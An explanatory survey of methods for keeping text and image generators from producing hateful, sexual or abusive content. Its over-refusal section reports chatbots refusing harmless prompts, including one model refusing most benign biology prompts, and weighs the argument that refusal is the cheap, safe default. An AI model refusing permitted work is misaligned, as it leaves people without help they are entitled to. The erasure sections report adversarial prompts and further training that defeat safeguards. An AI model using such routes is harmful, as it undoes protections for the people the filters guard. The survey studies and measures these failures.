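Filters around the model, such as guard models, can catch some of the unsafe text that training fails to prevent. If 2% of replies to harmful requests are unsafe and a filter catches 90% of those, users receive unsafe replies to only 0.2% of such requests. This assumes that the filter catches unsafe replies from a trained model as often as it catches other unsafe text. It may catch fewer, because hate without abusive words is hard for both the model and the filter to recognize.

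Some systems rewrite a toxic reply instead of blocking it. For languages other than English, they often translate the text into English, remove the toxic language and translate it back. According to the survey of multilingual methods, this can change the meaning and erase cultural nuance.

Retraining an open-weight model can undo its safety training, even by accident. *DataShield* (2026) reports that training on one set of ordinary instructions severely weakened Qwen2.5's safety but not Llama 3's.

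### Which method has the best evidence?

For hateful text, the evidence is strongest for safe-completion training. OpenAI's controlled comparison with refusal training reported results for hate separately, and malicious hate prompts were among those where safety improved most. DPO and expert steering also reduced toxicity substantially, but in tests where models continued a text, which are weaker evidence of how a chatbot handles requests.

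The same method also comes out ahead for sexual text, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-5 did clearly better than o3 on malicious requests for erotic content, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training. The controlled comparison found no comparably large gain in this category. An automated grader applying OpenAI's own policy produced the results for both categories. The data-filtering experiments have no separate results for sexual output, so they cannot show whether removing erotica from the training data would work better.

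## How are image and video generators kept from producing unsafe material?

Developers can clean the training data, steer the generator's output during generation, alter the trained model to stop it depicting a chosen concept, or put filters around the model. Altering the model now removes most nudity from the output of some recent generators. It works less well on gore and can damage pictures of related things, and ordinary further training may undo it. Commercial services therefore depend heavily on filters, which work only while the company runs the model.

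### Cleaning the training data

Stable Diffusion and many other open-weight generators were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of more than 5 billion web images with their captions, published by the German nonprofit LAION. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), led by Abeba Birhane, compared two of LAION's lists, one of 400 million images and one of 2 billion, and found that the rate of hateful captions was nearly 12% higher in the larger list. Filters that examined only the images also missed some hateful captions, and generators learn from both images and captions.

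David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and found 3,226 suspected entries. Outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released Re-LAION-5B, which leaves out 2,236 links to suspected CSAM. The cleaned dataset helps people training new models but can't change models already trained on the original.

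Filtering training images can have side effects. Before training DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images. The word "woman" then appeared 14% less often in the captions, while "man" appeared only 6% less often, and a generator trained on the remaining images produced fewer images of women. OpenAI largely corrected this by giving more weight to the kinds of images the filter had made rarer.

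Stability AI filtered even more strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0, removing every image that a classifier gave more than a 10% chance of being unsafe. This also removed many harmless pictures of people, and users complained about how the model drew them. For version 2.1, the company continued training with a much looser threshold of 98%. In the T2ISafety benchmark, version 2.1 was hardly safer than version 1.4.

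Removing forbidden pictures from training data can't stop a generator from combining things it learned separately, such as children and adult nudity. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, two US nonprofits, therefore recommended in 2024 that developers remove child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from training data and also keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual content.

One way to keep an image generator from producing child sexual abuse material is to remove pictures of children from its training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested this lawfully by using images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse material. If even a small percentage of the pictures of children stayed in the data, a user needed only a few more attempts to get the stand-in than with an unfiltered model. Even after perfect filtering, further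 training could restore a model's ability to generate images of children. The filtered models also became worse at drawing things related to children, or drew them differently.

The study concludes that such filters offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Glasses are a small addition to a picture, so the number of extra attempts could differ for other combinations. Removing adult sexual images instead would probably do less harm to a general-purpose generator, but later training could also restore its ability to make them.

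### Steering a picture as it forms

At each step, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture. It makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference. Kil and colleagues, in their work on example-based guidance, give the standard formula:

estimate = *ε*(∅) + *s* [*ε*(*c*) − *ε*(∅)]

Here *ε*(∅) is the noise estimate without a prompt, *ε*(*c*) is the estimate with the prompt *c*, and *s* sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture.

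Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced together with the I2P prompts, makes a third estimate for *h*, a written description of unsafe content. It then subtracts the direction in which that description pulls the picture:

safe estimate = estimate − *γ* [*ε*(*h*) − *ε*(∅)]

The strength *γ* varies across the picture and is zero wherever the picture isn't moving towards the unsafe content.

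Real estimates contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two of them shows the arithmetic. Suppose the first number measures the pull towards a person and the second the pull towards nudity:

| | Person | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Without a prompt, *ε*(∅) | 0 | 0 |
| With the user's prompt, *ε*(*c*) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| With the unsafe description, *ε*(*h*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary estimate, *s* = 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
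| Safe estimate, *γ* = 2 | 1.8 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the pull towards nudity. It also slightly weakens the pull towards a person, because the unsafe description is partly about people.

On the I2P prompts, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced the share of images flagged as inappropriate from 39% to 9%. The team's classifiers wrongly flag harmless images at about that rate, so most of the images still flagged may have been harmless. Adversarial prompts are much harder to defend against. When Farashah and colleagues tested a strong setting on three sets of them, NudeNet still flagged 82% of the images, compared with 93% without protection.

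Kil and colleagues argue that one broad description of unsafe content is too blunt, because it changes the whole picture. They divide each kind of harm into smaller families, such as naked bodies and sexual acts. Each family has example phrases, example images and a safe replacement, such as "clothed person". Their method then works in three stages:

1. At each step, compare the direction of the user's prompt with the direction of the harm, and start to intervene once the two are similar enough.
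2. Find the regions of the picture that match each family.
3. In those regions only, add the direction of the safe replacement and subtract the harmful one.

The scenery behind a naked figure should therefore stay much the same. The example images also help when a prompt refers to something harmful only indirectly.

These methods don't work with every generator. Nguyen and Patel (2025) point out in *CGCE* that FLUX and some other recent models no longer make a separate estimate without the prompt, so the difference can't be calculated. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave out the subtraction.

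### Erasing a concept from the model

Concept erasure changes a trained generator's parameters so that the model no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity. The safeguard is therefore part of the model, not a separate component that someone could switch off.

#### Training towards a safe target

The most common baseline is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD). It keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The edited model learns to produce the following target whenever the prompt names the concept *c*:

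target = *ε*₀(∅) − *η* [*ε*₀(*c*) − *ε*₀(∅)]

The terms do different jobs:

- *ε*₀(∅) is the teacher's estimate without a prompt, which leads to a picture of nothing in particular.
- *ε*₀(*c*) − *ε*₀(∅) is the direction in which the concept pulls the picture.
- *η* sets how far the edited model moves in the opposite direction.

Training reduces the squared difference between the edited model's estimate and this target. If *c* is the unsafe description in the table above and *η* is 1, the target is −0.1 for a person and −0.5 for nudity. After training, a request for nudity pushes the picture away from nudity and slightly away from people.

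That side effect is the main complaint of Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*. An empty prompt contains no information about the person or the scene, so ESD can change both. Kim and colleagues instead generate a nude image, use an editing program to dress the subject, and keep the pair only if the rest of the picture has barely changed. The clothed version then replaces the empty prompt in the target:

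target = *ε*₀(safe) − *η* [*ε*₀(unsafe) − *ε*₀(safe)]

The edited model therefore learns what to draw instead of nudity, as well as what to avoid.

#### Editing the weights directly

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. It changes the matrices *W* that convert the prompt's embeddings into signals for the part of the network that draws. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write its goal as finding the change Δ that minimises

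‖(*W* + Δ)*C*ₑ − *WC*ₐ‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*C*ₖ − *WC*ₖ‖²

*C*ₑ contains the embeddings of concepts to erase, *C*ₐ those of their replacements and *C*ₖ those of concepts to keep. The first term makes an erased concept produce the same signal as its replacement, so the model might treat "nude person" like "person". The second term penalises any change to the concepts to keep. A computer can solve this equation directly, in about 12 seconds for FLUX.

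Sun and colleagues argue that adding Δ disturbs the model more than necessary. In a small experiment with the concept "cat", they halved all the weights in these matrices and saw almost no effect. Rotating all the columns of a matrix together changed the cat into something else, while rotating each column separately ruined the picture. They therefore replace *W* + Δ with *PW*, where *P* is a rotation, which preserves the lengths of the columns and the angles between them. Their method can erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. The cat experiment is only an illustration, but it may explain why small edits sometimes damage unrelated pictures.

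#### Training against hostile prompts

An erased concept often returns when someone uses a prompt designed to bring it back. AdvUnlearn searches for such prompts during training and teaches the model to resist them. This makes the model much more robust, but the search takes a lot of computation and can reduce image quality.

Farashah and colleagues developed TEA, a method that needs less computation because it changes only the text encoder, the part that converts a prompt into numbers. They used a language model to write 250 pairs of prompts, each pair describing the same scene with and without nudity. They train a second network, the discriminator, to identify from the encoder's output which prompt mentioned nudity, and they train the encoder to make the discriminator fail. They also keep the encoder's output for the safe prompts close to the original. The whole process takes about five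 seconds.

The idea behind TEA is that the drawing part of the model can't depict a difference that it doesn't receive. Farashah and colleagues express this as a limit on risk:

risk(unsafe prompts) ≤ risk(safe prompts) + *d* / 2

Each risk is the probability that a prompt leads to the unwanted concept. The distance *d* measures how well the best classifier could tell the encoder's output for unsafe prompts from its output for safe ones. If no classifier could do better than chance, *d* would be 0 and both kinds of prompt would carry the same risk. Training reduces *d* but doesn't bring it to 0, and the guarantee covers only the kinds of prompt used to measure it.

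The table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first column gives the share of images that NudeNet flagged, averaged over three sets of adversarial prompts. FID measures how much a set of images differs statistically from a reference set, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts, so higher is better.

| Method | Flagged as nude | FID | CLIP score |
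|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | – | 31.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 82.3% | 13.5 | 30.0 |
| UCE | 43.4% | 11.8 | 31.3 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 12.0 | 30.6 |
| SalUn | 4.0% | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.4 | 29.2 |
| TEA | 1.1% | 14.0 | 30.7 |

SalUn removes almost as much nudity as AdvUnlearn and TEA but damages ordinary pictures far more. The difference in removal between AdvUnlearn and TEA is too small to matter, so TEA's advantages are speed and a somewhat better match between pictures and prompts. NudeNet's false alarms affect the exact rates but are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between UCE and TEA.

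### The move to newer generators

Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, is still a standard test model. Farashah and colleagues compared 11 methods on it but only three on Stable Diffusion 3.5, because most of the others did not apply to the newer design. On version 3.5, TEA reduced the average share of flagged images from 42.8% to 7.5%, while the other two left it at about 25%. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) observe in *GEM* that much of the research on erasure targets older designs, so the most capable generators have the least mature methods.

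Erasure methods made for older image generators can fail on newer designs. Older generators have separate layers through which the prompt influences the picture, and ESD and UCE often change only those layers. Z-Image, a recent single-stream model, joins the prompt and the picture into one sequence and processes both with the same weights. In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that applying the older methods directly to Z-Image turned its pictures into noise. Changing how the model handled the word "nude" also changed how it drew everything else.

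Their solution is to apply the changes only when the model processes the prompt. With this restriction, older methods work again, but they either leave too much nudity or spoil the pictures. Z-Erase therefore adjusts the balance between the two goals during training:

loss = *L*(erase) + *λ* *L*(preserve)

*L*(preserve) rises when the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts moves away from the original. If it rises faster than a set tolerance, the software increases *λ*, which gives preservation more weight in the next step. Otherwise the software lowers *λ*, which allows more aggressive erasure.

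On the 4,703 I2P prompts, Z-Erase reduced NudeNet's detections of nudity from 649 to 161, and another classifier's detections of violence from 1,086 to 324. UCE did slightly better on nudity, with 157 detections, but its CLIP score on ordinary prompts was only 21.7, compared with 31.3 for Z-Erase and 31.5 for the unmodified model. Adversarial prompts still made the Z-Erase model generate nudity in up to 43% of attempts.

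GEM is designed for FLUX and other flow-matching generators. These models predict a velocity, the direction in which the unfinished picture should move, instead of the noise. GEM compares the edited model's velocity for an unsafe prompt with two velocities from the original model:

loss = max(0, *d*₊ − *η* *d*₋)

Here *d*₊ is the distance to the original velocity for a safe prompt, and *d*₋ is the distance to the original velocity for the unsafe one. If *η* is 1, *d*₊ is 0.6 and *d*₋ is 0.2, the loss is 0.4, and training pulls the edited model towards the safe direction and away from the unsafe one. The loss is 0 once the safe direction is closer. GEM applies this to the first few steps of image generation, which strongly influence the final picture. GEM takes about three and a half minutes to erase nudity from FLUX, while ESD takes 32 minutes.

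### Removal, quality and damage to nearby concepts

Grebe and colleagues tested erasure methods on FLUX in all three respects. In the table, removal is measured by the share of images that NudeNet flagged when prompts plainly asked for nudity. FID compares each edited model's ordinary pictures with the original model's. To measure damage to nearby concepts, the team erased Albert Einstein in a separate test and checked how often a vision-language model still recognised Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama.

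| Method | Flagged as nude | FID | Other people recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0 | 100% |
| UCE | 73% | 2.5 | 77% |
| ESD | 56% | 4.1 | 55% |
| EraseFlow | 42% | 8.3 | 58% |
| GEM | 10% | 8.2 | 83% |

GEM is clearly best at removing nudity, even though each rate in the first column comes from only 100 images. UCE changes ordinary pictures least, but it removes hardly any nudity. Grebe and colleagues credit it with suppressing explicit content in 27 of the 100 images, but 23 had none before any editing, so UCE itself accounts for only four, compared with 67 for GEM.

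FID values from different papers aren't comparable. Here the unmodified generator scores 0, because its own pictures are the reference, while in the *Z-Erase* tests the unmodified generator scores 26.3.

UCE works better on narrow concepts than on nudity. It removed the cartoon characters Stitch and Son Goku almost completely, while three other characters remained recognisable in 95% of images on average. After GEM erased Son Goku, Naruto, another anime character, was recognisable in only 34% of images. A fast edit may therefore be enough for one character or person, but nudity can appear in many forms and needs a method that changes more of the model.

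Gore is harder to remove than nudity. When given prompts that mention blood, the original FLUX model produced images that a classifier judged unsafe 84% of the time. GEM reduced this to 51%, and the other methods to between 65% and 80%. Hate could be even harder to remove, because it often depends on how harmless things appear together, so there may be no single visual concept to erase.

Erasing a celebrity from a model helps prevent non-consensual intimate imagery because the model can no longer draw that person from a name alone. It doesn't protect anyone whose photograph a user uploads. It also becomes more difficult as more people are erased. When Farashah and colleagues used TEA to erase ten celebrities instead of one, recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.7% to 82.6%. Some rival methods appeared to erase celebrities partly because the models often drew no face at all, so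 a test of removal needs to check what the model drew instead.

These tests still miss the most useful cases, which are requests related to the erased concept. For example, a developer who has removed nudity from a model needs to know whether a request for a surfer at the beach produces ordinary swimwear or an overdressed figure. Grebe and colleagues recommend testing such requests, and note that most benchmarks cover only the erased concept or unrelated ones.

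### Adjusting the prompt, and applying it to video

Some methods leave the generator unchanged and alter the prompt's embeddings, the numbers that represent its words, before the image is generated. SAFREE finds words close to an unsafe concept and removes the unsafe part of their embeddings. This works fairly well with CLIP, the text encoder in older models, which tends to store different meanings in separate directions. Nguyen and Patel found that it works poorly with T5, the encoder in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. In the prompt "a naked woman", T5 spreads the meaning of "naked" into the embedding of "woman", so removing it from "naked" alone leaves much of the concept behind.

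Their own method, CGCE, examines the whole prompt:

1. A small classifier, trained on pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, estimates the probability that the embeddings contain the unsafe concept.
2. If the probability is 0.5 or less, the prompt goes to the generator unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the software calculates which small change to the embeddings would lower the probability fastest, and applies it mainly to the words most closely related to the concept.
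4. It repeats this until the probability falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed number of attempts.

CGCE's classifier correctly identified more than 99% of over 3,000 nudity prompts, but it also flagged 7% of ordinary image captions with CLIP and 11% with T5. CGCE alters flagged prompts instead of blocking them, so it can't fully preserve the quality of harmless pictures. It also adds computation to every request, whereas a model with unsafe concepts erased from it generates images as quickly as before.

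CGCE can also be attached to video generators because it works on the prompt. Nguyen and Patel describe erasure for video as an emerging field. Other researchers have adapted SAFREE's word filtering to video, combined prompt changes with steering of the noise, or retrained video models the way ESD retrains image models. A video method also has to keep people and objects consistent from one frame to the next. Changing the prompt makes this easier because it leaves the generator intact, but it can't remove a harmful sequence that arises from a harmless prompt.

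### Does erasure last?

People often train open-weight generators further so that they can draw a particular person, pet or style. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested whether erased nudity returns after ordinary training of this kind on an unrelated subject. The table shows the share of test prompts that led to a flagged image:

| Method | Before further training | After further training |
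|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% |
| ESD | 44% | 50% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% |

Co-Erasing was initially as effective as SHACE, but it later lost much of its effect. Its failure rate under one set of adversarial prompts rose from 12% to 77%.

The rates overstate nudity because Li and colleagues counted an image as a failure if NudeNet detected exposed feet, armpits or bellies. Some of the increase could therefore come from harmless images. But they found a similar pattern with guns, which they detected with a different classifier.

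SHACE, the team's method, is meant to make erasure last by controlling where the change is stored. A generator's attention heads determine how the words of a prompt influence different parts of the picture. Li and colleagues found that some heads barely change during ordinary training, and that in erased models these heads tend to return towards their original behaviour. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes its changes elsewhere. In the gun experiment, the failure rate after further training rose from 0% to 34% without this protection, but only to 6% with it.

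Models treated with SHACE could still learn new subjects about as well as the original model, so the method didn't simply make further training ineffective. But Li and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.0, all from 2022. They also say that no concept-erasure method guarantees protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the erased concept again. A developer who releases a model with a concept erased should therefore test it after typical further training as well as before release.

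### The layers around commercial services

Companies that run their own generators can combine several safeguards, as OpenAI does with filtered data, refusals and filters in ChatGPT Images. A prompt check can stop an openly abusive request before the system uses computing power on it, but only a check of the finished picture can catch harmful content that came from a harmless prompt.

At its launch in September 2025, OpenAI's video service Sora 2 checked frames and sound, and it let users put a real person in a video only if that person had recorded themselves for the purpose and given permission. A classifier cannot tell from the video alone whether someone has given permission.

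In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images, the filters blocked 21.9% of adversarial prompts, while another 1.09% got through and produced unsafe pictures. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the filters stopped about 95% of unsafe pictures (21.9 / 22.99). The true share is probably lower, since some of the blocked prompts might have led to harmless pictures. The card doesn't show how much of the protection came from each filter.

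Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without its filters. The developer also can't see the requests, suspend the user's account or fix weaknesses in copies that people already have. Training-data filtering and concept erasure are still worth using because they change the model itself, so their effects remain after download. They make misuse harder for people who run the model as released, but they can't stop someone who is willing to retrain it. For the most serious harms, such as CSAM, a developer has to decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

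## What do filters and refusals wrongly block, and who bears the cost?

Safety tools often block harmless text because it resembles abuse, and some of that text is written by the people the tools should protect. The evidence of this is strongest for speakers of African American English. Current chatbots rarely refuse the best-known harmless test prompts, but they still refuse many harder harmless ones, and filters outside the model can wrongly block more.

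### Dialect

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They used software to infer each tweet's dialect from its words, then compared the classifiers' mistakes on African American English and white-aligned English. One classifier wrongly called 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of inoffensive white-aligned tweets. The other classifier's corresponding rates for wrongly calling tweets abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%.

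The 46.3% figure comes from tweets found by searching for terms from a hate speech database, so it does not describe everyday tweets. But on a much larger set of ordinary tweets, both classifiers were still about twice as likely to label African American English offensive or abusive. The 46.3% could also be too low, because if the original raters wrongly labelled a harmless tweet offensive, a classifier that did the same would have counted as correct.

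The team also found that raters given no information about dialect judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when raters were told the dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the writer's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets, so the problem extends beyond two collections.

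Filters that check prompts for image generators can make similar mistakes. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 prompts from Standard American English into five other varieties of English. The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. A description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in the standard version and 0.69 in African American English.

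Not every dialect or filter showed this pattern. NSFW-T flagged fewer harmless prompts in Jamaican English than in Standard American English, and about as many in Indian English. OpenAI's moderation tool missed slightly more harmful prompts in Jamaican and African American English than in Standard American English.

The filters were reacting to something specific to the dialects, not just to unfamiliar spelling. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random typos to the standard prompts until a text encoder's output changed as much as it did for the dialect versions, and the typos did not reproduce the effect. However, all the dialect prompts were machine-written, and real speakers' prompts could produce different rates.

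### How a harmless word becomes a warning sign

A classifier learns which words appear more often in text that people have labelled toxic. Suppose the word "gay" appears in 6% of the toxic comments in a training set and 0.5% of the harmless ones. A simple classifier would multiply the odds of toxicity by 6 / 0.5, or 12, whenever a comment contained the word. If 10% of all comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the word alone raises them to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would flag "I told my parents I'm gay" even if every other word were neutral.

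These numbers are invented, but *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) describes two real biases that can produce such a pattern. Raters who don't know African American English may mistake it for abuse. Abuse also often targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic comments.

Larger models take more of the sentence into account, but they can still learn the same shortcut. Hu gives the example of a writer who says that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both flagged the statement as unsafe.

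Detectors' errors on reclaimed slurs are good evidence for this explanation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2021 test in which four hate-speech detectors passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. They passed almost all harmless profanity. Ordinary training data contains plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs, so the detectors had little chance to learn to tell friendly uses of slurs from hateful ones.

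Filters can also mistake friendly insults for abuse. The paper cites a study of prominent drag queens in the United States, who often trade mock insults to cope with hostility. A widely used toxicity tool rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Do newer guard models do better?

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* also reports an October 2026 test of five open tools in 11 languages. The harmless examples included counter-speech, friendly profanity and plain mentions of identity groups, and the English set added reclaimed slurs. The hateful examples contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows results in English for three of the tools, with the word list at two settings:

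| Filter | Harmless examples flagged | Hateful examples missed |
|---|---|---|
| Word list, very common words removed | 52.7% | 60.7% |
| Word list, all words | 70.2% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% |

A stricter word list has fewer misses but more false alarms. Qwen3Guard has fewer errors of each kind than either version of the list, so a better classifier can reduce both. Choosing between Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard again means trading misses against false alarms.

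These rates are far higher than in ordinary use because the harmless examples were chosen to resemble hate. Both guard models were also built to check requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. The paper discloses that its three authors work for or advise a company that sells moderation technology, but they tested only public tools and released the results for every example.

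The results for Arabic suggest that one group can suffer from both errors. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic examples, the highest rate in any language. It also missed 15.9% of the hateful ones, more than in any other language except Hindi written in Latin letters.

### What detoxification does to minority language

A biased classifier can do further damage when developers use it to make a language model less toxic. Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured the effect of three of them on perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

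perplexity = exp(−(1 / *N*) Σ log *P*(token))

*N* is the number of tokens, and *P* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

All three methods made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially tweets that mentioned minority groups or used African American English. One method roughly doubled perplexity on harmless white-aligned tweets and more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method.

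When crowdworkers compared continuations from detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2, the detoxified models did worse on African American English prompts and often changed the subject.

Filtering the training data has a similar side effect. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that models trained on filtered text were worse at predicting text about every group studied, with a larger decline for women than for men and for marginalised ethnic groups than for European Americans. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) notes that filters also remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

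#### Preference training

Developers now rely mainly on preference training, which differs from the methods used on GPT-2. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) tested 17 reward models, the networks that score replies during this training. They used software to translate prompts and replies into African American English, then checked whether each model still gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

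It is less clear whether reward models penalize African American English itself. All 17 models gave lower scores to text machine-translated into the dialect than to the original. But when tweets and speech from real speakers were compared with human translations into white-aligned English, nine models scored the African American English higher, six scored the translations higher and two showed no significant difference. The lower scores for the machine-translated text may therefore be partly due to unnatural translations.

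The large gaps found in GPT-2 therefore may not exist in current chatbots. The smaller loss of accuracy is still a concern, because a reward model that misjudges replies in a dialect trains the chatbot less well in that dialect. Preference training also didn't remove the negative associations with African American English that Hofmann and colleagues found in finished models.

### Over-refusal by chatbots

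Over-refusal means declining or blocking a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A standard test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench and FalseReject contain harder prompts of the same kind, and OVERT tests image generators for over-refusal.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent these text prompts to six models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The last column gives refusals of harmful prompts from another benchmark, StrongREJECT:

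| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

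These models now score about the same on XSTest, but they differ on the harder tests. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal rate was 3 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Flash's on the harmful prompts, but 26 points higher on the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard. A model can therefore refuse a high share of harmful prompts without refusing nearly so many harmless ones.

The table counts only refusals that the model itself wrote. For Opus 5, Anthropic's separate filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, bringing the total refused or blocked to 23.6%. The filter also blocked 16.3% of the harmful prompts. Counting only the model's refusals therefore understates both how much the product blocks by mistake and how well it is protected.

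Measured refusal rates also depend on how researchers count refusals. Across all the prompts in the study, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% based on a search for typical refusal phrases, but 20.9% according to the judges. The model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered anyway.

*ORFuzz* (2025) found that the labels in existing over-refusal datasets often didn't match people's judgments, so some refusals of prompts labelled harmless may be reasonable even though they count as mistakes. Over-refusal scores also cover many subjects besides hate and sex, and don't show whether models refuse some groups of users more than others.

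### Bodies, art and health information

Mistakes by nudity filters especially affect people who work with images of the body. A filter based on NudeNet could block a breast-examination leaflet because NudeNet doesn't account for context, and so could a policy as broad as UnsafeBench's.

The NudeNet tests did not sample work by artists, sex educators or health workers, so the results can't show how often these groups lose legitimate material. An art gallery could have a much higher rate of false alarms than a general collection of photographs, because nudes are common in art.

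Women may also be affected more than men. OpenAI's filtering of DALL·E 2's training data reduced mentions of women in the captions more than mentions of men. The classifier may have been more likely to label pictures of women as sexual, or the original data may have contained more sexual pictures of women. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test the classifier on pictures of men and women in the same poses and similar clothes.

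If a policy banned bare female chests but allowed male ones, even a perfectly accurate classifier would treat men and women differently and could block a breastfeeding guide.

### Is a false refusal cheap?

People who favour strict filters argue that a missed case can ruin a life, while a wrongly refused user loses a few seconds. This is a strong argument for strict filters on sexual images of children and of real people who have not consented, because one missed image can circulate for years and blocking a harmless one usually does much less harm. The argument is weaker for a rude joke that only the person who requested it will see.

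False refusals aren't always a minor inconvenience either, since users can't change their whole dialect as easily as they can rephrase one question. Xu and colleagues argue that biased systems push speakers of African American English to change how they write and may discourage them from using the systems at all. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Refusals can also make a chatbot useless for a whole subject. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign biology research prompts 91.7% of the time, although there were only 12 prompts, each tried five times.

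Critics of strict filters reply that the filters' mistakes harm the groups they should protect. The results on African American English, reclaimed slurs and drag queens support this, though the Jamaican English result shows that it isn't true of every group and filter. But loosening a filter also harms the same people, since a higher threshold would let through more abuse aimed at Black users along with more of their harmless posts.

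Which of the two guard models is better for English text depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. PolyGuard catches 79 more of every 1,000 hateful examples than Qwen3Guard, but it also blocks 345 more of every 1,000 harmless look-alikes. If the two kinds of text are equally common, PolyGuard is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a false alarm (345 / 79). If harmless look-alikes are ten times as common as hateful text, a miss must be more than about 44 times as bad. That weighting could be reasonable for a threat against a named person, but hardly for a mildly demeaning joke.

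### Which remedies work?

Because mistakes do more harm in some categories than in others, it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each. A service can block suspected intimate images of real people at a low score and profanity only at a high one. Separate thresholds for each category don't remove dialect bias, however. *How AI Fails* (2025), which lets users adjust the threshold of a common toxicity classifier, argues that one group is silenced more than another at any setting. Different thresholds for different dialects could even out the false alarms, but the software would have to guess each writer's dialect, which comes close to guessing their race.

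More direct evidence supports improving the training data. Kim and colleagues retrained a filter of the same design as NSFW-T on equal amounts of all six varieties of English, and the gap between the varieties disappeared. Most of the benefit came from the additional dialect examples rather than from a special training objective. The same machine translation produced both the training and test prompts, so the gain may be smaller for prompts from real speakers.

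The experiment with raters suggests that context can also help. A classifier that sees the whole conversation is more likely to recognise a joke between friends, but it must read more private messages. Even members of a targeted group disagree about particular uses of a slur. A forum for LGBTQ people can avoid some of the problem by giving a guard model its own policy on reclaimed words.

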